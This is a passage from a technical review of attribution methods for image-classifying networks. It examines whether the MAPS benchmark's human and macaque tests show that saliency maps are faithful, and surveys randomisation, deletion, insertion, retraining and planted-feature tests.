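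The experiment also bears on whether a network can replace human participants. Besides the network's maps, Müller and colleagues used masks based on people's eye movements and masks based on outlines people had drawn around the area they considered most relevant. For objects, people had error rates of only 4.0% and 4.2% on the two sets. The network placed the right category in its top five for only 35% of the eye-movement masks, but for 80% of the drawn ones.

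The researchers suspect that the eye-movement masks, which were often scattered blobs, confused the network. The network also had a much harder task, because it had to choose from 365 categories instead of accepting or rejecting one name. But a harder task alone would not explain why it did so much better with one set of masks than with the other. If the same thing happened in MAPS, a method whose masks are clear to people could rank low on the network-tested score.

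### How to rank all twelve methods

Muzellec and colleagues tested only SmoothGrad and deconvolution on primates, so the order of the other ten methods is still unknown. A first ranking would need no new trials. The researchers already have macaque accuracies for 1,320 clean photographs and human accuracies for 1,280, and they can compute the network-tested scores of all twelve methods on most of them. They would have to retrain the networks' final layers so that no network sees its test photographs during training. With 1,280 photographs, the uncertainty in the difference between two methods would be about ±0.03 to ±0.04, compared with around ±0.18 with 40 photographs.

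Ranking the methods with human participants takes more work, but the number of trials is manageable. One method tested on 240 photographs at a single budget, with 36 answers per image, takes 8,640 trials. MAPS used the same number for 40 photographs at six budgets. For comparing methods, it is better to spend the trials on photographs than on budgets. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose 240 new photographs, 24 for each of the ten objects. Collect 108 answers to each clean photograph from 108 people, which makes 25,920 trials.
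2. Make masks with all twelve methods on ConvNeXt, and add four controls: random pixels, the centre of the picture, an edge detector and part of the object's outline filled in. Every mask shows exactly 5% of the pixels.
3. Recruit 576 other people. Each sees every photograph once, with 15 photographs under each of the 16 masks. This gives 36 answers per masked image, four for each distractor, and 138,240 trials in total.
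4. Compute the primate-tested score for each mask. Resample the photographs 10,000 times, keeping the 16 masked accuracies and the clean accuracy of each photograph together, and rank the masks in each resample.
5. Report the range of ranks that each method occupies in 95% of the resamples, and whether it beats the best control.

A mask with a 5% budget can't show the whole of a typical object, but in MAPS people were still 84% accurate with it.

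The experiment would take 164,160 trials. At three seconds per trial and 15 Canadian dollars an hour, the rate Muzellec and colleagues paid, paying participants would cost about 2,050 Canadian dollars before platform fees. Rajalingham and colleagues collected more than five times as many human trials for their 2018 comparison.

With 240 photographs, a difference between two methods would have an uncertainty of about ±0.07 if people's accuracies under the two masks correlate at 0.8, and about ±0.10 if they correlate at 0.6. This precision should be enough to separate good methods from bad ones, but not methods with similar scores. The researchers would need around 25,000 photographs to reliably detect a difference of 0.01, so they should expect groups of similar methods instead of a strict ranking of all twelve.

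They should then retest the three leading methods and deconvolution on a second network. They should also retest these four methods, along with the best control, at a second budget. These nine extra sets of masks would add 77,760 trials. Given the results from Dresden, a set of indoor scenes would be useful to add later.

Macaques can't take part in the same design, because two animals would have to see each photograph hundreds of times. A smaller experiment could compare three kinds of mask, from the best method, deconvolution and the best control, on all 1,320 photographs the animals already know. With nine answers per masked image, this makes 35,640 trials, or about ten days for two animals at the pace of the macaques in the 2018 study. Each animal would see a photograph 13 or 14 times, so the researchers should reward answers to masked images at random to limit learning. Recording from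 IT cortex while the animals view these masked images would show directly whether the best method's pixels produce a response closer to the one the whole photograph produces.

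## What a high score shows about the network, and what it does not

An attribution method that ranks first on human or macaque behaviour does not necessarily show what the network used. Muzellec and colleagues encourage the view that it does. They present their results as an empirical basis for choosing among attribution methods, and write that aligning a network's strategy with that of humans ensures that it uses "causally meaningful evidence rather than spurious correlations". Whether a high score supports any of these claims depends first on who looked at the masked images.

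### When people or macaques view the masks

Once the mask exists, the network does not affect the primate-tested score. If an edge detector kept the same pixels, primates would see the same images and the score would be identical. A high score therefore shows that the visible pixels are enough for primates to still find the same photographs easy and the same ones hard, but it doesn't show why the method selected those pixels.

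The network can affect the score only through its role in producing the mask. If a method's masks score higher than those of an edge detector and every other control that uses no network, the network probably helped to find the useful pixels. But it may not have used those pixels in its decision. A network trained on a thousand categories has learned features that respond to eyes and fur, and an attribution map may highlight the eyes and fur even when the network recognises a dog by the snow around it.

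To test how much of a score depends on training, researchers could give the network random weights, make new masks with the same attribution method, and show them to people. If SmoothGrad scored 0.50 with the trained network and 0.45 with the random one, most of its success would come from the photograph and the network's architecture. This control would take no more trials than testing one extra attribution method. A large gap would show that training affects the map, but not that the map is faithful.

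### When the network views the masks

The network-tested score combines two things: how well the mask preserves the network's own behaviour, and how primate-like that behaviour was to begin with. Let *h* be people's accuracies on the clean photographs, *c* the network's accuracies on the same photographs, and *m* its accuracies on the masked versions. The score is the correlation *r*(*m*, *h*), and a standard identity splits it up:

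*r*(*m*, *h*) = *r*(*m*, *c*) × *r*(*c*, *h*) + *r*(*m*, *h* | *c*) × √((1 − *r*(*m*, *c*)²)(1 − *r*(*c*, *h*)²))

The first product multiplies preservation, *r*(*m*, *c*), by the network's consistency with people before masking, *r*(*c*, *h*). The partial correlation, *r*(*m*, *h* | *c*), measures any agreement with people that appears only after masking. The identity also holds for Spearman correlations, because they are ordinary correlations between ranks.

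Three invented cases have the same score for different reasons:

| Case | Preservation, *r*(*m*, *c*) | Consistency before masking, *r*(*c*, *h*) | Agreement added by the mask, *r*(*m*, *h* given *c*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

In case A, the mask keeps nearly everything that determines the network's behaviour. In case B, the mask damages that behaviour much more, but the score is just as high because the network resembled people so closely before masking. Scores from different networks are therefore hard to compare.

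Cases A and C could be two attribution methods applied to the same network, one that has ConvNeXt's reported consistency of 0.53. The method in case C hides much of what the network normally uses. For instance, the network may classify every dog in snow easily. If the mask removes the snow and leaves the muzzle, the network has to rely on the muzzle and begins to fail where people fail. The method scores higher because it makes the network behave more like a person than it did on the whole photograph, but this is nearly the opposite of explaining the network's original decision. Reporting *r*(*m*, *c*) next to each score would distinguish the two cases and require no participants.

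### Four combinations

A network may or may not rely on the parts of a photograph that primates use, and a map of it may or may not be faithful. For a photograph of a zebra, this gives four combinations:

| What the network uses | Is the map faithful? | What the map selects | Likely primate-tested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stripes and head, like people | Yes | The stripes and head | High |
| The stripes and head, like people | No | Scattered patches of grass | Low |
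| A watermark in the corner | Yes | The watermark | Low |
| A watermark in the corner | No | The stripes and head | High |

The second row could also lead to a high score, because an unfaithful map may highlight the right object by accident. For example, a map of a zebra's edges would show many of its stripes even if the network mainly used the shape of its head.

The watermark case matters most to someone checking a network for flaws. Suppose many of the zebra photographs in the training set came from one picture agency, which printed its name in the corner. The network learns to classify a photograph as "zebra" by the agency's name when it is present, and by the stripes when it is not. The table below compares a faithful mask with one that always shows the zebra, using invented accuracies for six photographs. Photographs 1, 4 and 6 have the watermark.

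| Photograph | People, clean | People, faithful mask | People, zebra mask | Network, faithful mask | Network, zebra mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (watermark) | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 4 (watermark) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 6 (watermark) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
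| Spearman correlation with people, clean | | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

People who see only a watermark have to guess, so the faithful mask gets a primate-tested score of 0.14. The mask's network-tested score is also low, at 0.20, because the network is almost certain of its answer on the same images, including photograph 6, which people find hardest. The zebra mask scores far higher on both tests, even though it hides the only thing the network needed on half of the photographs. A developer who chose the higher-scoring method would be reassured by pictures of zebras and miss the flaw.

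MAPS reduces this risk by starting with the network that behaves most like primates on clean photographs, but this helps only if those photographs expose the flaw.

A vision scientist could be quite satisfied with the zebra mask, because they can use it to answer a question about people. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko argued in 2022, three years before the first two co-wrote MAPS, that AI researchers usually want to know how the parts of a network contribute to its output, whereas neuroscientists need those parts to correspond to something in the brain, such as an area or a known process. In their view, the two fields can pursue these aims independently. Success at one therefore does not guarantee success at the other, and a ranking by behavioural validity serves the neuroscientist's aim more directly.

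### Guided backpropagation and random weights

There is good evidence that an attribution method can match human maps well without being faithful to the network. Of the methods that Langlois and colleagues tested in 2021, versions of guided backpropagation matched human maps best. But Adebayo and colleagues had reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* in 2018 that guided backpropagation produces almost the same map after a network has lost everything it learned.

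Their weight-randomisation test works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map of a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the final layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

If a map shows what a trained network used, it should change when randomising the network removes its training. The researchers tested this on Inception-v3 with ImageNet, randomising the network in 17 stages, and on smaller networks with handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The maps from the vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not on any of the networks.

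In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images, because the labels it had learned had nothing to do with the pictures. Its gradient and SmoothGrad maps again differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had recognised the digit.

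For input times gradient and integrated gradients, the results depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores. When they did, the correlation between old and new maps fell to about zero as soon as the top layers were random. When they took absolute values, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. To explain this, they multiplied the same picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers and found that the picture's structure dominated both results.

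For example, suppose a digit of uniform brightness covers 20% of an image, and the rest is black, with a value of zero. Two maps made by multiplying each pixel by independent, normally distributed random numbers have an expected correlation of zero, but their absolute values have a correlation of about 0.58. Black pixels score zero in both maps, so an EMI with a budget of 20% would show the whole digit for either map, even though neither contains any information about a decision.

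This matters for MAPS because Muzellec and colleagues take absolute values before choosing the top pixels, which discards the signs that changed most clearly in the test. Input times gradient and integrated gradients came second and third in their ranking on pairs of networks. Some of that success may come from the brightness and colour of the photographs. The effect should be weaker than in the digit example, because few pixels in an ordinary photograph are close to zero.

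### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed mathematically where the stable maps come from. They began with a network of one layer of random filters, followed by ReLUs and a layer of random output weights. Each filter *w* is applied to a small patch *y* of the image, and its ReLU passes on a signal only if *w* · *y* is positive.

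The random filters point in all directions, so their average is zero. But the filters that respond positively to *y* all point at least slightly towards it. If the filter weights have a standard deviation of *s*, and filters that do not respond count as zero, the average is

*s*/√(2π) × *y*/‖*y*‖

For a patch of two pixels with values of 0.6 and 0.8, this average is about 0.24*s* and 0.32*s*. The ratio between the pixels is the same as in the patch, so averaging the active random filters reproduces the patch up to a scale factor.

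The ordinary gradient also uses only the active filters, but it multiplies each one by an output weight that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative output weights, so the contributions add up. With enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, whichever category the user wants to explain. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, a close copy requires at most on the order of a thousand filters.

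Deconvolution produces noise in this simple network because it doesn't use information about which filters were active. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, largely restores that information, and deconvolution then reconstructs the image too. Many convolutional networks, including VGG-16, contain max-pooling.

Training only partly changes this. In a trained VGG-16, the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and guided backpropagation redraws the rest. Nie and colleagues found that randomising the final, fully connected layers barely changed the map, which confirmed that those layers contribute little. They also compared maps for two randomly chosen categories across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and the vanilla gradient's maps differed much more between categories than those of guided backpropagation or deconvolution.

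In one example, they altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people would hardly notice, but VGG-16 then classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The vanilla gradient map changed markedly. The maps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution stayed almost the same, although the decision they were supposed to explain had changed.

An attribution map that redraws the picture without its uninformative parts may work very well as a mask for human viewers. In a picture of a panda, for example, it would keep the eyes and outline. Such a map could score well on behavioural validity without explaining much about the network's decision.

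The top and bottom of the MAPS ranking fit the randomisation results fairly well. SmoothGrad, which came first, changes when the weights do, and deconvolution, which came last, partly reconstructs the input image. The middle fits less well, because guided backpropagation came fifth, ahead of the vanilla gradient in seventh. The human comparison adds little here, because deconvolution may be the same as the vanilla gradient on ConvNeXt, which has no ReLUs.

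### How much the randomisation test proves

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents passing the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should satisfy. Passing is not sufficient, though. A method that used the network's weights to generate a meaningless random pattern would pass perfectly, because new weights would give a completely different pattern.

Failing the test is more informative, but researchers disagree about what counts as a failure. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods from 2018 as fully passing. It also notes that some methods produced attribution maps that differed numerically between trained and random networks but still looked much the same. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a transformer called HiT with two similarity measures, and the rank correlation fell more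 steeply than the ordinary correlation when the final layer was randomized. A method could therefore pass a strict threshold on one measure and fail it on the other.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of tasks confounded the experiments, so some of the failures may reflect the tasks instead of the methods. For example, if an image shows a digit on an empty background, any network that responds to the image has to respond to the digit, so even faithful maps of a trained and an untrained network would overlap.

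A random network can also produce attribution maps that follow the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter across the image, followed by ReLUs, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a patch of plain sky, usually all or none of them are active, so neighbouring pixels get the same score. At an edge, only some are active, and the score changes. Even the ordinary gradient, which is correct by definition, therefore resembles an edge detector in this network. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, SmoothGrad's maps also turn into a noisy edge picture as a network is made more random.

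Some similarity between the two maps may therefore be accurate. This weakens the case against methods whose maps change only moderately, but it does little to defend guided backpropagation, because the theory explains why its maps stay the same and the panda example doesn't involve random weights.

For a benchmark based on EMIs, the most relevant similarity measure is the fraction of visible pixels shared by a mask made from the trained network and one made from the random network. Two random masks that each reveal 5% of an image share 5% of their visible pixels on average. If a method's masks share 60%, most of what people see in its EMIs doesn't depend on what the network learned.

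### Good predictions with different explanations

We could learn little about people from even a faithful map if networks can predict human judgments using different information than people use. Re Depaolini and Hasson tested this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (April 2026), using judgments of how real or AI-generated a picture looks.

The researchers took an existing set of 2,400 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated and removed those whose prompts asked for unrealistic pictures, which left 1,367. They froze the weights of six networks trained on other tasks and added a small new network to each, which they trained to predict the authenticity ratings. They trained ten versions of each small network, with different starting weights and different splits of the images.

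The best networks reached a correlation of about 0.63 with the human ratings, which the researchers describe as about 80% of the noise ceiling. This correlation is 77% of the 0.82 ceiling set by the human data alone, and 81% of a stricter ceiling of 0.78 that also allows for differences between the ten versions.

This success was partly misleading because people's ratings of authenticity correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of image quality, so a network could predict authenticity well by detecting blur and other defects. The researchers therefore calculated how well each network predicted authenticity after removing the variation that image quality could explain. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between Grad-CAM maps from the ten versions.

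| Network | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Authenticity, with quality removed | Agreement between versions' maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

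The two VGG networks predicted authenticity better than EfficientNetB3, but they relied almost entirely on image quality to do so. Their maps were also among the most reproducible. Accurate predictions and stable maps therefore did not show that a network was using the right information. The same problem could affect MAPS, which chooses its reference network by how well it predicts human behaviour.

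Maps from different networks agreed much less than maps from versions of the same network. With Grad-CAM, the correlations between networks were low to moderate, and with LIME they were mostly low. With a method that covers square patches of several sizes, they were near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGGs. The choice of network would therefore change which parts of a picture appear to make it look real to people. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are "weak evidence for cognitive mechanism".

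Because the original networks were fixed, the high agreement between versions in this study shows only that the small additions were stable. The low agreement between networks may come partly from noisy methods. LIME's simplified models, for example, captured only around half of the variation in the networks' predictions. The researchers ran no randomisation tests and relied on Grad-CAM's earlier results. Judging authenticity may also depend on the whole picture in a way that recognising a zebra doesn't, so the result may not carry over to object recognition.

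Still, the situation resembles MAPS, where other networks may match people almost as well as ConvNeXt does. Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest that choosing between conflicting explanations would require an outside human standard. Masked images can provide one, since they could show which network's pixels are enough for people to recognize the object, though not which network's map is faithful.

### When a high score is evidence of faithfulness

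Masking has the advantage of being an intervention, because researchers change what the viewer can see and measure the effect. If the network still gives the same answers when only 5% of the pixels remain, those pixels are sufficient for its answers, which is at least relevant to faithfulness.

A high score should also make it more likely that a map is faithful to the network if independent evidence shows that the network uses the same parts of photographs as people. A faithful map should then select pixels that people use, while many unfaithful maps won't. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the increase in probability.

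The numbers below are assumptions for illustration. Before the test, the map has a 50% chance of being faithful, for either kind of network. A faithful map of a primate-like network scores high when tested against primate vision 80% of the time, and a faithful map of any other network does so only 10% of the time. An unfaithful map scores high 30% of the time for either kind of network, because some unfaithful maps just mark the object.

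Let *q* be the prior probability that the network is primate-like. The probability of a high score is 0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) if the map is faithful, and 0.3 if it isn't. With equal priors for the map,

P(faithful | high score) = (0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)) / (0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) + 0.3)

The table applies this to two values of *q* and also gives the probability of each of the four combinations after a high score:

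| Combination | Chance of a high score | Probability afterwards, *q* = 0.9 | Probability afterwards, *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primate-like network, faithful map | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Primate-like network, unfaithful map | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Other network, faithful map | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Other network, unfaithful map | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Map is faithful (both cases) | | 0.71 | 0.44 |

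If the network is very probably primate-like, a high score raises the probability that the map is faithful from 0.50 to 0.71. If the network probably isn't primate-like, the same score lowers that probability to 0.44, because a map that predicts primate vision well is then more likely to misrepresent what the network does. A high score leaves the probability unchanged when *q*, the probability that the network is primate-like, is about 0.29.

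The result also depends on the 30% chance that an unfaithful map scores high. That chance could be 60% if edges and outlines are enough to do well. Even with a *q* of 0.9, a high score would then raise the probability of faithfulness only to 0.55. Requiring maps to beat an edge detector and other controls makes it harder for unfaithful ones to score high.

The argument works only if the evidence for *q* is separate from the score. A high score also makes it more likely that the network is primate-like, but researchers can't use the score to raise *q* and then count it again in favour of the map. Consistency on clean photographs is separate evidence, but it is weak, because ConvNeXt's consistency is only moderate and the VGG networks in the authenticity study show that correct predictions can come from the wrong information.

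Muzellec and colleagues could get stronger evidence without new trials. They could run ConvNeXt on the 2,000 masked images from their Bubbles experiment and check, separately for each photograph, whether it succeeds with the same fragments as people. Comparing masks of the same photograph controls for some photographs being hard for everyone. The test uses no attribution method, so it wouldn't favour any of the twelve.

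## Testing separately whether a map is faithful to its network

Researchers test a map's faithfulness by experimenting on the network itself, without people or macaques. They can randomise the network's weights, remove pixels from the photograph, retrain the network without those pixels, or plant a feature that the network is known to use.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the pixels of a photograph in order of rank, starting with the highest, and records the network's probability for the category after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank picture and adds the pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the two scores as averages over all *N* pixels:

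deletion = (1/*N*) Σₖ *F*(photograph without its top *k* pixels)

insertion = (1/*N*) Σₖ *F*(blank picture with only the top *k* pixels)

A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The table uses invented probabilities and only five steps:

| Test | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, attribution map | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
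| Deletion, random order | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Insertion, attribution map | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Many researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, which gives 0.67 for the map and 0.17 for the random order. Some papers reverse the direction of the deletion score, so that higher is better. Gevaert and colleagues describe a version that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. *DAVE* (2026), which introduces a method for vision transformers, counts a larger area under the deletion curve as better.

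If the hidden pixels are filled with grey, the pictures in an insertion test are EMIs at successive pixel budgets. Muzellec and colleagues could therefore compute most of an insertion curve from their existing EMIs by averaging the network's probabilities instead of correlating them with primate accuracies.

The main weakness of both tests is that their results depend on the fill. Suppose the two-pixel network *F* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ has pixel values of 0.1 and 0.9. If removing a pixel sets it to zero, removing pixel 1 lowers the output from 1.2 to 0.9, and removing pixel 2 lowers it to 0.3. Input times gradient ranks pixel 2 first, so it gets a better (lower) deletion score than the vanilla gradient, 0.15 against 0.45. If removal instead darkens a pixel by 0.1, removing pixel 1 lowers the output by 0.3 and removing pixel 2 lowers it by 0.1. The vanilla gradient then gets the better score, 0.85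 against 0.95, although neither map has changed and both correctly describe the network.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, derive a general version of this result for linear networks. With a fill of zero, input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible deletion score. With random noise added to each removed pixel, they give the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad as the best methods. (Their noise is never negative, so strictly the pixels with the lowest gradients should go first. Either way, the best order depends only on the gradients.)

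Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 fills. The ranking by deletion changed greatly with the fill. The ranking by insertion was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike the network's training images. Picard and colleagues think insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly turn the blank picture into something familiar.

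No method tested for filling in removed pixels both removed the information and kept the picture familiar to the network. Using a realistic generated background doesn't solve this. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, the generator replaces the missing snow with more snow, and the network's output stays the same. Gevaert and colleagues limit the problem by removing at most 15% of the pixels.

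### Removing pixels and retraining

When deleting pixels makes a network's accuracy collapse, the cause may be that the picture is unfamiliar to the network, not that information is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs got only 0.5% of these right, compared with 76.68% of clean ones, but one trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%.

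They therefore proposed remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute a map for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks on each altered dataset, from random starting weights.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after removing random pixels.

If accuracy is 0.60 after removing the top half of the pixels and 0.70 after removing a random half, the map ranks informative pixels highly. Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, ranking the only four informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the removed features were useless, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones were left.

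On three large photograph collections, the vanilla gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad also did worse than the random ranking. Only VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares each gradient before averaging clearly beat both controls.

These results depend on how a method treats signs. When the researchers squared the scores of the three basic methods, all three did slightly better than random. MAPS takes absolute values, which rank pixels in the same order as squares, so the finding that gradients are worse than random doesn't apply directly to it. Taking absolute values before averaging would make SmoothGrad similar to its successful squared version, while taking them afterwards would keep it closer to the unsuccessful one. Which order MAPS uses is unknown, so its top-ranked method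 could resemble either version.

Hooker and colleagues also retrained networks on images that kept only the top pixels, but this barely separated the methods. EMIs also keep the top pixels, but the viewers are not retrained. In a smaller experiment, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing pixels selected using integrated gradients or guided backpropagation didn't lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

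The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the original one. Suppose every zebra photograph has a watermark, the original network relies on it, and a faithful map marks it. When ROAR removes the watermark and retrains, the new network learns the stripes instead, and accuracy falls only from 0.95 to 0.94. ROAR therefore gives the faithful map a poor score. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their benchmark because it measures which pixels are informative in the dataset rather than which pixels a particular network uses.

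Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. Song and colleagues give a counterexample with two random pixels, where the correct label is always the value of pixel 1. If a map marks pixel 1 for every network, removing that pixel reduces the retrained network to chance accuracy. The map then gets the best possible score, although it contains no information about any network.

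### Planting a feature

Researchers can also choose in advance which feature the network will use. For instance, they could label photographs "A" or "B" at random, add a small watermark to every A, and train a network on them. Nothing else predicts the labels, so if the network is 99% accurate on new photographs made in the same way, it must be using the watermark. If the watermark covers 2% of the picture, a map with 60% of its total score on the watermark correctly marks the feature, and a map with 3% misses it.

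A method that picks out edges might highlight the watermark without using the network. To control for this, researchers can train a second network on photographs where the watermark appears equally often in both categories. A faithful map of that network should give the watermark little weight. Gevaert and colleagues describe a related design by Yang and Kim (2019), who pasted objects into scenes and trained networks to classify either the object or the scene.

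Planted features have limits. The network may use only one letter of the watermark, so the test can't show whether a map ranks the pixels inside it correctly. On the B photographs the evidence is the absence of a watermark, so it's unclear which pixels a map should mark. A method that works for a small, sharp logo also may not work for fur or stripes.

The grid tests of Rao and colleagues use ordinary photographs instead, but in the basic version the network takes the whole grid as input. Suppose a map gives the four quarters 50, 10, 10 and 30 points for the first photograph's category, so the share in the correct quarter is 0.5. If the first and fourth photographs show different breeds of dog, features of the fourth may raise the score for the first one's breed, so the 30 points could be faithful.

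Rao and colleagues remove this ambiguity in a version called DiFull. They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own classifier, so the other three photographs can't affect its score. They also put the same category in two opposite corners. A method that marks both corners is certainly wrong, because it marks whatever resembles the category rather than what the classifier used.

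Grad-CAM makes this mistake in one example with butterflies, probably because it gives each learned feature a single weight and applies that weight wherever the feature occurs. DiFull is very good at detecting such errors, but it can't distinguish a map of a dog's muzzle from a map of its ears, because both lie in the same quarter.

### How methods fare in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations mostly use the older gradient methods as baselines for new ones. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares a new soft-mask method with several others on DeiT-III-B, a vision transformer, using a grey fill. The table shows the new method's average lead with 95% intervals, assuming positive differences favour it. The units are presumably percentage points.

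| Compared with | Lead on deletion | Lead on insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 43.3 (41.3 to 45.3) | 45.5 (43.6 to 47.5) |
| Integrated gradients | 26.9 (24.8 to 29.1) | 29.0 (26.9 to 31.2) |
| SmoothGrad | 26.5 (24.7 to 28.1) | 29.1 (27.3 to 30.8) |

The new method's lead over *DAVE* on insertion is only 9.8 points, so both are well ahead of the older methods. Judging roughly from the new method's leads over them, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are practically level, and input times gradient is about 16 or 17 points behind. On pairs of networks in MAPS, input times gradient came second, just ahead of integrated gradients. This difference is a reason not to treat the MAPS ranking as a ranking of faithfulness, although the results don't directly contradict each other because the networks differ.

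High scores on these tests are becoming harder to interpret because some methods now optimise them directly. Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce maps with the best possible deletion and insertion scores. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for an order of image regions that quickly restores the network's answer when the regions are added and destroys it when they are removed. This is a reasonable way to look for important pixels, but the search may also exploit the network's odd reactions to masked pictures. Schinagl and colleagues take steps during training to reduce such artefacts. A method optimised for deletion and insertion needs a different kind of test, such as DiFull or a planted feature.

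*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also optimises the two scores. It reports insertion minus deletion for 1,000 photographs with two kinds of fill, because earlier work found the measure sensitive to its settings. Picard and colleagues tested a metric that other researchers had designed to make rankings more stable. When they used more methods and fills, the metric didn't fully remove the effect of the fill.

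Faithfulness metrics agree poorly with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between them, and that the best method on one metric was often the worst on another. Gevaert and colleagues extended that work to more metrics and eight datasets. They also concluded that the metrics seem to measure different properties, and that results from one dataset don't necessarily hold on another. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated these measurements with the methods of 2025 and 2026. In the August 2026 architecture benchmark, the methods did not differ significantly on either faithfulness measure.

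### Whether maps help people judge a network

A faithful map could still be useless to the person reading it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested usefulness with 320 lay participants. Each saw a photograph and a ResNet-34's answer and confidence, then decided whether the answer was correct. Most participants also saw one kind of explanation. One was extremal perturbation, which searches for the small area that maximises the network's score. Another was a prominent-object map, made by a separate network that finds the main object without using the classifier.

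| Explanation shown | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None (confidence only) | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The classifier was wrong on about two thirds of the images, some of which the researchers had altered to fool it. Someone who always rejected its answer would therefore have been right about 67% of the time. On ImageNet, the attribution maps did not differ significantly from the prominent-object map, which contains no information about the classifier's decision. The six experts who saw similar photographs averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%.

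The researchers also correlated participants' accuracy with three automatic scores, including the Pointing Game, that measure how well a map locates the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The correlations for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on either dataset ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 participants and tested whether maps helped them learn to predict a network's answers. Participants studied 15 photographs with the network's answers and maps, in three sessions of five. After each session they predicted the network's answers to seven new photographs, shown without maps. The usefulness score divides their accuracy by that of people who had trained without maps, so 1 means no benefit. The control was a map of visually prominent areas made without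 the network.

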